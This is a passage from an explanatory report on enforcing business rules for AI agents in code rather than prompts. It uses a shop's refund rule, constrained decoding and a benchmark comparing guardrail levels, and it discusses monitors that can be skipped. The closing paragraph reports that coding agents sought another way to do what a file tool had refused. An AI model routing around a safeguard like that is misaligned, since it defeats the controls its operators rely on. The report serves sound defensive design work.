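Moving a rule into code doesn't guarantee that the code runs. Agent Script has a block for checks after the model has responded, but if a developer marks a tool's result for direct display to the customer, the software can end the cycle early and skip that block. A check placed there fails Anderson's requirement that a monitor always be invoked. Salesforce tells developers to move any required logic to the start of the next stage.

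### One refund rule, written twice

The invented shop from the start of this report could write its refund rule as a sentence in the agent's prompt: "Refund damaged goods within 30 days of delivery, and never pay back more than the customer paid." Or it could write the rule as code that runs between the agent's tool call and the payment:

```
limit = order.price_paid - order.already_refunded

if order.customer != session.customer:
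    refuse()
elif days_since(order.delivered) > 30:
    send_to_staff()
elif amount > limit:
    refuse()
else:
    pay(order, amount)
```

Writing a rule as a sentence in the prompt takes a minute, while coding it takes a developer perhaps half a day with tests, say $400, and someone has to maintain the code. But the code costs almost nothing to run, whereas the model has to process the sentence again with every message. Salesforce found larger savings of this kind. In the old Agentforce, where a model made every decision, even a simple conversation needed at least three model calls, each adding delay and expense.

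If the shop gets 20,000 refund requests a year and 400 of them break the rule, a model that fails to apply the rule in its prompt to 3% of those 400 will wrongly grant 12 refunds. At $48 each, they cost $576, so the code barely pays for itself within the year. If customers discover that arguing works and the error rate rises to 30%, the loss is $5,760. With the rule in code, the error rate stays at zero as long as the database is correct.

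The code's first line also prevents repeated refunds, which the written rule doesn't mention. Salesforce warns that a model may keep calling the same tool if the tool remains available and the model has no instruction to stop. If it issued a $48 refund three times, each refund would obey the written rule. The code prevents this by subtracting what the shop has already refunded, just as an insulin pump subtracts the insulin still active in the body.

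Suppose the shop's courier announces that it marked 300 parcels as delivered a month before they arrived. Until a developer changes the rule, the code sends all 300 customers with broken goods to the staff at $4 a case. That costs $1,200, twice what the code saved in a year. A model with the rule in its prompt might read the courier's notice and make a sensible exception for most of these customers, but it might also make one for a customer who invents a notice. The shop has to decide whether it expects honest customers with unusual problems to outnumber dishonest ones with convincing stories.

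The shop can use both. Code should cap the size of refunds, and the prompt should guide choices under that cap, such as whether to offer a replacement first. The prompt should also state the rule that the code enforces. Otherwise the agent may tell a customer that a refund is coming just before the code blocks it, which would put the shop in Air Canada's position. In Salesforce's bank example, the script avoids this by writing the explanation of a failed transfer, including the shortfall, from the values it has just checked, and the model only delivers it.

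### Valid format, wrong refund

The software must be able to read the model's output before it can apply any business rule. A format check can only reject a finished output and request another, whereas constrained decoding prevents format errors while the model is generating text. A language model produces text one token at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step. In constrained decoding, the software removes the tokens that would break the format and chooses among the rest.

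Suppose the next token must begin an amount written in digits, and the model gives a 50% probability to "forty", 30% to "4", 15% to "$" and 5% to "9". The software discards "forty" and "$" and scales up the remaining probabilities to add to 100%, so "4" gets 0.30/0.35, or 86%, and "9" gets 14%. The output will always have the right format unless the model reaches its length limit before finishing.

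It can still be the wrong refund. A customer of the shop has bought a coffee machine for $48 (order A-1043) and a grinder for $95 (order A-1034), and the coffee machine arrives broken. The model mixes up the two numbers:

`{"order": "A-1034", "amount": 95.00, "currency": "USD", "reason": "damaged"}`

The refund request is correctly formatted, and the shop's code approves it because the order belongs to the customer, the amount matches what they paid and the 30 days haven't passed. If the software displayed "Refund $95 for the grinder?" before paying, the customer could catch the error, although a dishonest customer would say yes.

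A strict format can also cause errors if it has no option for unclear cases. If every output must contain an order number, the model has to supply one even when the customer's message doesn't show which order they mean. The format should include a way to ask the customer a question or pass the case to a person.

Researchers disagree about whether strict formats also make answers worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) found that models did worse on reasoning tasks when they had to answer in a fixed format, but better on some classification tasks. In some of the tests, the model wrote its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't help. The company .txt repeated some of the tasks with different prompts and reported that constrained answers were at least as accurate as free ones. It makes software for constrained decoding, so it has an interest in that result, but its criticism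 that the original prompts weren't comparable is serious. A developer can avoid much of the risk by putting the reasoning field before the answer field, or by letting the model reason freely first and fill in the form afterwards.

### Which rules stopped misuse

Sigdel and Baral's March 2026 benchmark, which the opening section used to show the harm from false blocks, also compares kinds of rule. It tests them in levels, each adding rules to the one before. Each rule level had 45 runs (five task groups, three levels of simulated faults and three repetitions), so the published percentages convert to whole numbers of completed runs.

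| Rules in force | Misuse blocked | Harmless calls blocked | Runs completed, of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 16 |
| Format checks | 0% | 0% | 16 |
| Lists of allowed and forbidden tools | 0% | 0% | 16 |
| Limits on the values in a call, the number of calls and the cost | 59.7% | 6.7% | 6 |
| Approval for risky calls, and removal of secrets from results | 68.1% | 6.7% | 3 |

Almost all the protection came from limits on values and budgets. The lists of permitted tools achieved nothing because most of the misuse consisted of bad values in calls to those tools, such as a file path that led outside the project. Similarly, a list that lets the shop's agent issue refunds doesn't limit their size. Format checks also scored zero, which is odd because the planned misuse included a time limit set to the word "fast", which a check on data types should reject.

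The limits on values and budgets also caused most of the loss in completed tasks, which fell from 16 runs to 6. That drop is too large and consistent to be chance. The last level added some protection and lost three more completed runs, but both differences could be chance. The benchmark simulated the approvals, so it did not test how carefully people would have answered the requests.

Besides blocking misuse, strict rules reduced unnecessary calls. Without rules, the runs made 3.8 times as many calls as the tasks needed, because failed calls were repeated over and over. At the strictest level, they made 1.4 times as many. For a shop that pays for every model call and payment request, that saving might make up for part of the loss in completed tasks.

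The benchmark used recorded calls and no language model, so nothing in it could react to a refusal. Sigdel and Baral's software explains each refusal and suggests a correction, such as a path inside the project. A live agent could use the suggestion to finish the task, so the benchmark may overstate the loss of completed tasks. It may also overstate the protection, because a live agent might look for another way to do what the rule forbids, as Li and colleagues' coding agents did when the file tool refused a write.
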